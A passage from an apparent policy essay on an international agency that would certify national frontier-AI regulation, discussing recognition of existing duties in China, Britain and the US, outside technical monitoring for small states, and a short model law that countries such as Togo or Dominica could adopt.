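But recognition only helps a state that already imposes the required duties. China would still need duties specifically for frontier developers, though its ministries could probably impose them without a new act. Britain has no equivalent duties to recognise, and the United States has them only at state level. It would be more honest to admit these two on a promise to meet the requirement by a deadline.

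Many of the 159 UN members without an AI act have few AI companies and lack the officials to supervise them. These states are the most likely to use the technical monitoring that Trager and colleagues want the agency to offer. It would save their governments the cost of setting up a technical body, updating it as standards change and protecting the sensitive data it collects. The monitoring could also speed up certification, and might make it cheaper for the agency because its staff would already be monitoring the companies there. The agency could also send experts to help build a national regulator.

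Outside monitoring may also be more believable. Hans Blix, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which reassure people more than a notice saying that the building's owner has checked the lift. Spying is a smaller worry in these countries than in the United States or China, because they have no leading developer whose methods an inspector could steal.

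The arrangement works only if governments act on the agency's findings. A government would still have to pass a law that lets inspectors in, gives their reports legal effect and sets penalties, and then impose those penalties on a company that may be one of the country's largest investors. The agency could make passing the law easy by publishing a model of a few pages. Togo or Dominica could adopt it without creating a regulator of its own, and would then have a better claim to membership than a state with a long AI act and no inspectors.
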